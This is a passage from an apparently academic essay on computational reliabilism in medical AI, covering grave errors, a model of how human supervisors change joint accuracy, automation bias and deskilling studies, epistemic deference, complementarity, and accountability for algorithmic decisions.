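Humphreys has objected that the rate of true outputs is the wrong measure because it treats all errors alike. In a 2020 talk, he argued that a single egregious error can stop us treating an algorithm as a basis for knowledge, even if it barely changes the error rate. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

Durán, who thinks the challenge is real, illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. On the new rocket, a number for horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it. The error was insignificant when counted as one failure among many successes, but nobody would still call the software reliable for that rocket.

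Durán's defence consists of four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising a judgement that an algorithm is reliable:

- *Bad luck.* If a grave error was random, the algorithm may still be reliable. To find out, people should run it again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.
- *Conditional reliability.* A face-recognition system that fails when people wear masks may still be reliable when they don't. Users should suspend their judgement while the masks are on, and need not abandon it.
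- *Defeat.* Users may go on relying on an indicator of reliability only until a better one becomes available that would undermine their belief in the output.
- *Social scrutiny.* Where the error arose because nobody had thought of the relevant indicator, debate among experts can take precedence over the other indicators.

Durán admits that these conditions will probably not cover every case. He also asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty. That seems a fair question, since every experienced radiologist has probably made at least one terrible mistake, and we still accept that radiologists know about X-rays.

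The individual conditions are less convincing. Running the system again can expose a temporary hardware fault, but a trained network will usually give the same answer to the same film, so the test will classify nearly all its errors as systematic. Randomness also does little to excuse an error. A radiotherapy machine that gave a lethal overdose at random to one patient in 10,000 would be unsafe even if the overdose was hard to reproduce.

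Conditional reliability is more promising and is close to Buijsman's idea of a local range. It works when people can describe the bad conditions in advance, as they can with masks. But Durán also says that NarxCare, the system that mistook a woman for a drug abuser because of her pets' prescriptions, was reliable in every case except hers. If defenders of an algorithm may remove each grave error from the range after it happens, no algorithm will ever count as unreliable. Buijsman rules this out by forbidding anyone to choose a range by where the process succeeds. An acceptable range would have to leave out everyone whose pets' prescriptions appear under their own name, and somebody would have to know who those people are.

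The conditions about defeat and social scrutiny describe how sensible people respond to a mistake. Neither helps a doctor who is looking at a flag and has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

The defence therefore refutes the claim that one grave error always destroys an algorithm's reliability, but it does not answer Humphreys's underlying point that the quality of errors matters as well as their number. Durán still defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, a definition that does not account for how bad an error is. Buijsman also leaves open whether worse errors should count more.

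A reliabilist could reply more simply by defining reliability as how often a system is right and considering the gravity of its errors when deciding how to use it. Suppose that each of the invented system's 490 false alarms does 1 unit of harm, that nine of its ten misses do 20 units each, and that the tenth kills a patient, which counts as 1,000. The total is 1,670 units. Correcting the fatal error would raise the system's accuracy only from 95 per cent to 95.01 per cent but reduce the harm from its errors by 60 per cent. Humphreys is right that the accuracy figure doesn't show this, but it doesn't follow that the system's other outputs were any less likely to be true.

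Sometimes a grave error does give reason to doubt the other outputs. If the network missed a collapse in the tenth patient that any medical student could see, it may be responding to something other than the collapse, and the hospital has reason to check its results on similar films. But an error that occurs once in 10,000 films will probably not show up in a test on a few hundred, so the hospital may have no warning of it before a patient is harmed.

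## What a human supervisor does to reliability

A common safeguard against an AI's errors is a human supervisor who reviews its outputs and can reject or change them before they take effect. In the invented hospital, the supervisor is the doctor who sees the flag. A reliabilist has to assess her as well as the system, because the belief that a patient has a collapsed lung is hers, and whether it is true depends partly on how she evaluates the flag.

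### Reliability for a particular user

Computational reliabilism, as Durán and Formanek define it, attributes reliability to a computational process. Schmidt and Blatt object that a computation alone does not produce anyone's belief. Someone has to read the result, interpret it in light of what she already knows and decide what to think. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that these steps are part of the process whose reliability should be assessed, so the same system can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another.

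If a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will probably be more cautious.

Schmidt and Blatt discuss the radiation map of a rescue robot from a research project called KIARA. Police officers could steer the robot remotely through a place such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its map currently covers radiation from solid objects only, although a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. Gamma rays can also overlie alpha or beta rays, which the map does not show. If part of the map shows no radiation, an officer who knows these limits would conclude that the robot has found no radiating solid object there, which is probably true, whereas an officer who does not know them would conclude that the area is safe, which may be false.

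Schmidt and Blatt use "computer reliability" for how often a system's outputs are correct and "human-computer reliability" for how often a user's resulting beliefs are true. The second depends heavily on the first, but a certifier who tests only the software measures only the first. They therefore want certification to cover users' training too.

In practice, the hospital could measure rates for groups, such as doctors who have had the training and doctors who have not. Otherwise it would need a separate rate for every doctor, and a critic could worry that this makes the generality problem worse.

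Expertise in a task may be a poor guide to how well someone will use an AI for it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, which they worked on first alone and then with one of two language models. At least 38 per cent of the variation in their ability to work with a model could not be predicted from their ability to work alone. Those who were better at inferring what information the model had did better with it, but no better alone. None of the questions was medical, but the result suggests that a hospital should not assume its best radiologist will be the best supervisor of an AI.

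### A model of joint accuracy

Suppose an AI gives one of two answers, "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", and is wrong at rate *e*. A supervisor reviews every output. She corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The right answers at the end are the correct outputs she leaves alone plus the errors she corrects:

joint accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*

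The invented X-ray system misreads 500 of 10,000 films, so *e* is 5 per cent. If *c* is 50 per cent and *f* is 2 per cent, the supervisor corrects 250 errors and wrongly changes 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs. Accuracy rises from 95 to 95.6 per cent.

Now suppose the vendor improves the system until it is wrong about only 100 films. The same supervisor corrects 50 errors but spoils 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so accuracy falls from 99 to 97.5 per cent. She is as skilled as before but has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil.

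She improves accuracy only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, which means that *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. She breaks even when

*f* = *ec* / (1 − *e*)

| AI's error rate | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy with this supervisor | Break-even value of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 93.2% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 95% | 95.6% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 98% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99% | 97.5% | 0.5% |

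Solving the same equation for *e* gives *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 3.8 per cent for this supervisor. When the AI's error rate is below that, the hospital gets more right answers by not letting her change the AI's answers.

The model weights all errors equally. Suppose instead that a miss does 20 units of harm and a false alarm does one, and that the improved system's 100 errors are 20 misses and 80 false alarms. By correcting half of each, the supervisor prevents 240 units of harm. If all 198 of her wrong overrides are extra false alarms, they add 198 units, so patients are better off even though accuracy has fallen. But if five of those overrides cause misses by dismissing correct flags, the added harm rises to 293 units and patients are worse off.

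How well the supervisor reads films on her own is also a poor guide to *c*. A doctor who finds 90 per cent of collapsed lungs by herself could still catch very few of the ones the system misses, because the small pockets of air it fails to detect may be hard for her to see too.

The values of *c* and *f* will not stay fixed either. People become less vigilant when they are tired or have a heavy caseload, and a supervisor who has just seen several hundred correct outputs may stop looking closely. Her *c* could then fall as the system improves, which would worsen the results in the last rows of the table. A software update that changes the kinds of error the system makes could also leave her looking for the wrong ones.

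### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

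Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In over 95 per cent of these systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so most resembled supervision.

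One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with it. Since *e* was 27 per cent in both tasks, the difference in accuracy with the AI must come from *c* and *f*. (The formula also works with more than two possible answers, as long as *c* counts only errors that people change to the right answer.) To reach 90 per cent on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more of the AI's right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

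Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but studies of generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse these studies, and the October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

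Combinations of people and AI did better in studies where the two divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. This is only a correlation, since those studies may differ from the rest in other ways.

These averages may underestimate trained supervisors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Those that gave such feedback tended to have somewhat better results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice, which amounts to measuring *f* and *c*. Twenty used novices. Attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, made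 it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

How people interact with the AI also seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann's participants could talk with the language model, and they improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed earlier experiments in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply, just as one cannot reply to a flag on an X-ray. On every item the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

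### Automation bias

The joint-accuracy model takes *c* as given, but seeing the AI's answer can stop a supervisor from noticing that it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments on automation bias in medicine.

In one study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

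| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the joint-accuracy formula to the measured rates. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the supposed AI, and by a small margin.

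A hospital cannot infer from these figures what to expect in practice. An error rate of 30 per cent is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Radiologists may also reasonably disagree about which of two neighbouring BI-RADS categories applies, so they would probably override fewer correct outputs on a yes-or-no question. The experiment does show that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

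Missing prompts can mislead people as well. In a study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71 per cent when they worked unaided and 39 per cent when they had the AI. If the doctors in the invented hospital behaved the same way, they would find about seven of the ten lung cases the system missed when reading the films unaided, but only about four after seeing no flag from the system. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

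Warnings and training do not reliably prevent people from following incorrect AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even when researchers had warned them that the system was unreliable. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

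The tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with whether it comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. When a second human reader sees the first one's opinion, either could therefore mislead the other in much the same way.

A supervisor's confidence is not a good check on an AI's reliability. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, it was often because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If a hospital treated agreement from a doctor who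 deferred in this way as independent confirmation, it would be counting the AI's opinion twice.

### Clinicians using language models

Language models make supervision harder in some respects. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a model's answers can be partly right, and that models express mistakes in the same fluent, confident language as everything else. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on an image, but that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

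In a trial that Sánchez discusses, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

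Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, physicians included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 65 per cent of consultations without AI assistance (78 of 120) and 75 per cent with it (105 of 140). The gain was much larger in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In one case, 85.3 per cent of the students with the model chose the right disease, and none of the other students did.

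Those students' role can hardly be called supervision. They had little chance of recognising a wrong diagnosis in a case they could not have solved themselves, so their accuracy on such cases came mostly from the model. The gains also show that people do better with a model than without one, but not that they improve on its answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would leave physicians fewer errors to correct and give more right answers that they could wrongly change.

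### Trials with patients

The best evidence about supervised AI in ordinary care comes from breast screening, where the results are much better than one might expect from the laboratory experiments. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the second group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

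Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44 per cent less reading. However, extra detections can include cancers that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts of interval cancers as 82 and 93. The 12 per cent reduction could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and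 specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The MASAI trial is evidence that the whole arrangement is reliable, including the rule that sent some women's images to a second radiologist. It does not show what the radiologists added to the AI, because no group's images were read by AI alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to showing this. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. This suggests that the radiologist added something, but the margins of error overlap, and a fair comparison would also have to count healthy women called back for tests.

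Two differences help explain the contrast with Dratsch's experiment. Automation bias does damage only when the AI is wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues included many AI errors in their test to see how readers would respond. In MASAI, the system also directed human attention to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

AI warnings have also improved survival, which matters more than detection. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians. An AI analysed the patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and in one group it warned the physician if a patient seemed at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other. The physicians still had to decide what to do, so the benefit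 came from the AI and the physicians together.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who is good at catching errors when a hospital installs an AI may not stay good at it. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a procedure in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

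Budzyń and colleagues studied how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after it had become part of their routine. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4 per cent) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but routine use of AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, and different patients or a seasonal change could account for some of the difference. They also did not test how well the doctors noticed adenomas that the AI had missed. But if skill did decline, a supervisor's *c* would probably decline too, and a hospital would get worse service whenever the AI was unavailable.

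Ibrahim and colleagues separate overreliance, an error of judgement on a particular occasion, from dependence, a lasting habit of using AI in place of one's own thinking. They are not very worried that calculators make people slower at mental arithmetic, since calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models, however, could weaken broader abilities, including the critical thinking people need to evaluate the models' answers.

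### When a supervisor should defer

If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, perhaps she should stop weighing its outputs against her own judgement. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, similarly hold that a human expert's verdict should *preempt* your own reasons, which means it replaces them instead of adding to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should treat highly reliable AI systems this way.

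The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose a system is right more often than you are on yes-or-no questions. When the two of you disagree, the system will usually be right. If you always defer, you will be as accurate as the system, but if you sometimes overrule it, you will probably be less accurate, like the supervisor who lowers accuracy from 99 to 97.5 per cent. But the argument assumes that you cannot tell which disagreements you are likely to be right about.

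Lange objects that an authority may not have considered everything you know, and that an AI's impressive record encourages people to assume it has. He also worries that AI systems can shape what people see and believe, and that they lack the hesitation or incoherence that might reveal a human expert's mistake. Finally, he objects that a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with no medical reasons. This last objection carries less weight for a reliabilist, since the doctor would still have the system's record as a reason.

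Lange prefers a *total-evidence* view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason that the user combines with her other reasons. In the invented hospital, a flagged patient has a 28 per cent chance of a collapsed lung, or odds of 19 to 49. Suppose the doctor also hears no breath sounds on one side of the chest, and that this finding is ten times as common among patients with a collapsed lung as among those without one. The odds rise to 190 to 49, or about 80 per cent. If she let the flag replace her other reasons, she would lose the information from the chest examination.

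This calculation works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with the condition and among those without it. Breath sounds may come close to independence, because the system has no access to them. The doctor's reading of the same film does not, because a fold of skin that caused the system's error may also mislead her. A defender of preemption could therefore accept the example and say that the system is an authority on films but not on patients, so its flag should replace only her reading of the film. That division seems reasonable and leaves much less to disagree about.

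Lange's practical rule is in fact close to this. A user should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

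When one of these conditions holds, an output is more likely than usual to be wrong. A supervisor who overrides only in those cases could keep *c* fairly high and *f* very low, as she must when the system is good. But someone has to notice that a condition holds. As Sánchez observes, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so a doctor on the ward is unlikely to discover a recurring error by herself. The team that compares flags with CT scans is more likely to find it and can warn her.

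The system could also help. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a generative system should tell users what to do about a limitation, not just state that it is uncertain. An X-ray system could similarly warn that a film came from an untested type of machine and recommend that a radiologist read it.

Lange thinks his view provides an *epistemic* case for human oversight, separate from moral arguments about responsibility, because a person has to recognise the exceptions. That case holds only where supervisors correct more errors than they introduce, or at least prevent more harm than they cause. He also hopes that keeping people engaged will preserve their skills. The Polish results give some reason to doubt this, since those doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves and still found fewer adenomas without AI than they had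 before it was introduced.

### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Researchers say that a human and an AI achieve *complementarity* when the two together make fewer errors than either would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}

where *L* measures error on a set of cases with known answers. They propose treating a history of complementarity as a reliability indicator within computational reliabilism. On their account, an outsider such as a patient or a regulator is justified in believing a team's prediction if and only if a reliable human-AI interaction produced it. Past complementarity is one piece of evidence that the interaction is reliable.

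Ferrario and colleagues do not claim that complementarity is necessary or sufficient. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, yet a doctor who always accepts its output is part of a perfectly reliable process. And if two team members are right 40 and 45 per cent of the time alone, the team achieves complementarity by being right half the time, though nobody should rely on it. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse than the AI. They therefore want researchers to report other indicators, including results for subgroups and how stable the team's performance is over time.

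Complementarity can mislead even as one indicator of reliability among several. Suppose the hospital's supervisor reads 92 per cent of films correctly by herself. With the original system, the team achieves complementarity because it scores 95.6 per cent, more than either partner alone. The team's score rises to 97.5 per cent with the improved system, but it no longer achieves complementarity because the AI alone scores 99. Yet a patient has more reason to believe the team that uses the improved system. The team's own accuracy is better evidence of its reliability, and anyone who has measured complementarity already knows it.

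Complementarity could still be evidence of future reliability, because if two partners have often caught each other's errors, a new fault in one may be less likely to get through. That would matter to Durán, who treats reliability as a propensity and not just a past frequency. Complementarity is also useful for deciding whether the supervisor should keep reviewing outputs. A hospital may have legal or moral reasons to keep her even if she lowers accuracy slightly, but it should know about the loss in accuracy.

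Ferrario and colleagues also ask what resources a gain in accuracy requires. If the supervisor spends one minute on each of the 10,000 films, she works for 167 hours to add 60 correct answers. If she reviewed only the original system's 680 flags, with the same *c* and *f*, she would need just over 11 hours. She would dismiss 245 of the 490 false alarms and wrongly dismiss about 4 of the 190 correct flags. Accuracy would rise to 97.4 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent when she reviews every film.

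She does better reviewing only the flagged films because the system is wrong about only 10 of the 9,320 films it clears. Reviewing the cleared films too would let her catch about five of those errors, but she would also raise about 186 new false alarms. Even if a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, reviewing only the flagged films does less total harm. She may well wrongly override far fewer cleared films than flagged ones, which would change this conclusion, so the hospital would need to measure *c* and *f* separately for each group.

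## What accountability adds to accuracy

If the hospital's supervisor reviews only the flagged films, no second reader sees the 9,320 films the system clears, and ten of those show a collapsed lung. One of the ten patients may later ask who decided that her film needed no check. The hospital can reply that the arrangement is right 97.4 per cent of the time. That explains why the hospital chose the policy, but she also wants someone to be accountable for it.

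People are accountable for a decision if others can call on them to explain it and bear its consequences. Some philosophers think nobody should rely on AI in high-stakes work unless someone is accountable in this sense. Others think it is enough that the system is reliable and comes with honest information about how reliable it is.

### Decisions that people can contest

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept the reliabilist view that people can justifiably believe a reliable model's outputs without knowing how it reached them. They think anyone who acts on an opaque model's outputs is already treating reliability as sufficient.

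Their objection concerns decisions about people. Officials deciding which prisoners to release, for example, use COMPAS, an algorithm that scores the risk of reoffending. In law, medicine and banking, institutions usually let people challenge a decision that affects them and require the decision-maker to show how it fits the rules. Smart and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions need *moral* justification as well as justified belief. The person affected must be able to contest the decision, and somebody must be accountable for it. A prisoner cannot tell a model about extenuating circumstances, and in the words of *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an algorithm "holds no commitments and answers for nothing". People therefore have to meet both requirements by building procedures around the model's output. Smart and colleagues call these procedures a moral "wrapper".

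Reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, so this is not really an objection to it, despite the paper's title. A judge could be certain that a prisoner will shoplift again and still have no right to keep him in prison.

Opacity also seems less important here than Smart and colleagues suggest. Suppose officials replaced COMPAS with a printed table that adds five points for each earlier conviction. Everyone could understand the table, but a prisoner would still get a hearing only if some official had the authority to depart from the score. People can also contest the output of an opaque system. A patient can ask for a CT scan. The woman whom NarxCare marked as a drug abuser could have explained that the prescriptions were for her pets, if someone had told her which records the system used and someone else had been willing to listen. Contesting an output therefore takes some information about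 its inputs, but not a full account of the computation.

Smart and colleagues also object that a model can give the rate of rearrest among 10,000 similar prisoners but cannot explain why one of them would be rearrested. The same is true of a doctor who quotes survival rates. A prisoner can reasonably demand the chance to show that he differs from the group in some relevant way, which is again a demand to be heard.

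### From a justified belief to a treatment

Durán, who co-developed computational reliabilism, also thinks that reliable outputs are not enough for action. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Ganapini 2021) summarises a paper of the same name by Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma. In their view, a physician can be justified in believing a reliable system's output but should not follow it "blindly without further assessment". Ganapini describes this as a difference between believing a system's report and treating it as a sufficient reason for a decision. She suggests that acting may require stricter evidence than believing, and that a reliable system may still be unfair.

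Acting does not always require stricter evidence than believing. A flag that is correct 28 per cent of the time justifies asking for a second look, but not believing that the lung has collapsed. A better reason for Durán and Jongsma's view is that the state of a patient's lung is only part of what her doctor must consider. Suppose a CT scan confirms that a flag is correct, but the patient is dying of cancer, is breathing comfortably and does not want a tube in her chest. The doctor is justified in believing the flag but not in acting on it, and a more accurate system would not change that.

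This argument requires a doctor who knows the patient and her wishes. The doctor need not second-guess how the system read the film, and doing so can make the results worse when the system is good. "Further assessment" could mean applying this knowledge of the patient or rechecking the system's reading, and the case for the first is much stronger.

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that physicians who cannot explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, even if the AI is reliable. Chan would allow opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose results the physician can confirm independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. The X-ray system would qualify as a co-pilot because a CT scan can confirm what it flags. A system that predicts which patients will die within a year would not, because nobody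 can confirm the prediction in time to use it.

Chan discusses an objection from the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors already prescribe lithium although nobody can explain why it works. This seems to count against a strict demand for explanation. A psychiatrist can tell a patient how often lithium helps and what side effects to expect. The emergency doctor can likewise say that a computer flagged the film, that about 28 in 100 such flags are right, and that a scan will show whether this one is. A patient can make a sensible decision with that information, though it would not satisfy a patient who wanted to know what the computer had seen.

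### Trust between scientists

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI undermines the usual account of why scientists may accept one another's results. She calls that account the "necessary trust view" and traces it to the philosopher John Hardwig. Members of a large research team depend on work that they don't have the time, and often the expertise, to check. They have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable value judgements, such as how many false positives to tolerate. On this view, such trust makes sense only towards people who can be held responsible. Science supports this trust with training, peer review and records that others can inspect later.

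A biologist who does not understand an ordinary instrument, such as her microscope, can trust the engineers who do. But Koskinen thinks users cannot trust developers in this way when an AI system is essentially opaque. Not even its developers know everything relevant to how it reaches its results, so nobody can take "full, informed responsibility" for the choices built into it.

She considers whether a scientist and her AI could count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some philosophers allow this only if the human can notice when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster. (Researchers have designed a small printed patch that makes classifiers report a toaster in almost any scene.) But she might well miss an equally serious error that was less absurd.

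Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that developers can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it, provided they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and its processing follows accepted procedures. He compares them to the parents of a three-year-old, who are usually liable for damage the child does even though they do not know everything that goes on in his brain. He adds that researchers are partly opaque to themselves, so if Koskinen's standard were right, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions.

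In a rejoinder that Peters quotes, Koskinen says that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed *epistemic* responsibility for it. The example of the child supports her distinction, since his parents will pay for a broken window, but nobody treats their liability as a reason to believe what he says. Peters's point about researchers is harder for her to answer. Koskinen holds that scientists can justify a claim publicly, whatever went on in their heads when they thought of it. But people can often publicly justify relying on an AI's output too, by showing how they tested the system.

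*Of opaque oracles* develops this kind of reply with the example of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. According to the paper, justified reliance on an opaque system requires that the system be reliable, that there be compelling empirical evidence of its reliability for the task, and that the researchers who gathered the evidence be trustworthy. It does not require trust in someone who understands the system. The evidence for AlphaFold2 was unusually good, because in a blind contest in 2020 its predictions were often almost indistinguishable from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment.

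Under this reply, science still depends on trust, but the trusted person has to know different things. The assessors only needed to know how to run a fair test, which people can understand completely, and did not need to understand the network. In the invented hospital, the evaluation team can explain every step of its comparison between flags and CT scans.

Koskinen's concern about value judgements is harder to answer in this way. A laboratory can measure a protein's structure. Testing the X-ray system can show how many misses and false alarms it produces, but not whether the hospital was right to accept twenty false alarms to avoid one miss. A person has to make that choice and answer for it. Some of these choices are also hard to notice. If the system does worse on women's films, the team will find out only if it thinks to compare results for women and men.

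### Whether communicating reliability is enough

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that developers should aim for reliable AI rather than morally trustworthy AI. Like Ryan, they deny that anyone can morally trust current AI, because it cannot do the right thing for the right reasons.

Dorsch and Deroy also argue that a capacity to act for moral reasons would not help. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to assess reports of child mistreatment. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with the family in the long term. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score. Below it, a staff member decides, and she has to work out when to rely on the score. Dorsch and Deroy ask us to imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect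 person. The staff member would still not know which of this person's scores were accurate, since someone can be morally perfect without knowing which facts predict abuse.

Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is useful when there is no track record. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know he will be careful. A system that developers have tested against known answers has a track record, so its users don't need moral trust. They need to know how reliable the system is, and Dorsch and Deroy recommend showing them a reliability score with each output, along with an explanation of what would have changed it.

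The argument is convincing as far as the machine is concerned, but the proposed remedy has a flaw. Dorsch and Deroy suggest the F1 score as a measure of the system's confidence. The F1 score combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into a single figure for a whole test:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the invented hospital this is 380/880, or 0.43. The screen would show 0.43 beside every flag, which would not help the doctor tell the 190 correct flags from the 490 false ones. She needs a probability for each film. Dorsch and Deroy mention that some methods supply one, which would be useful if about 80 per cent of the films given a probability of 80 per cent turned out to show a collapsed lung.

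Even good probabilities may not improve decisions. Zhang and colleagues concluded from a 2020 experiment that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI, but that this alone was not enough to improve their decisions with it. People also had to know something the AI did not. Dorsch and Deroy, however, cite the experiment as evidence that confidence scores make people more accurate.

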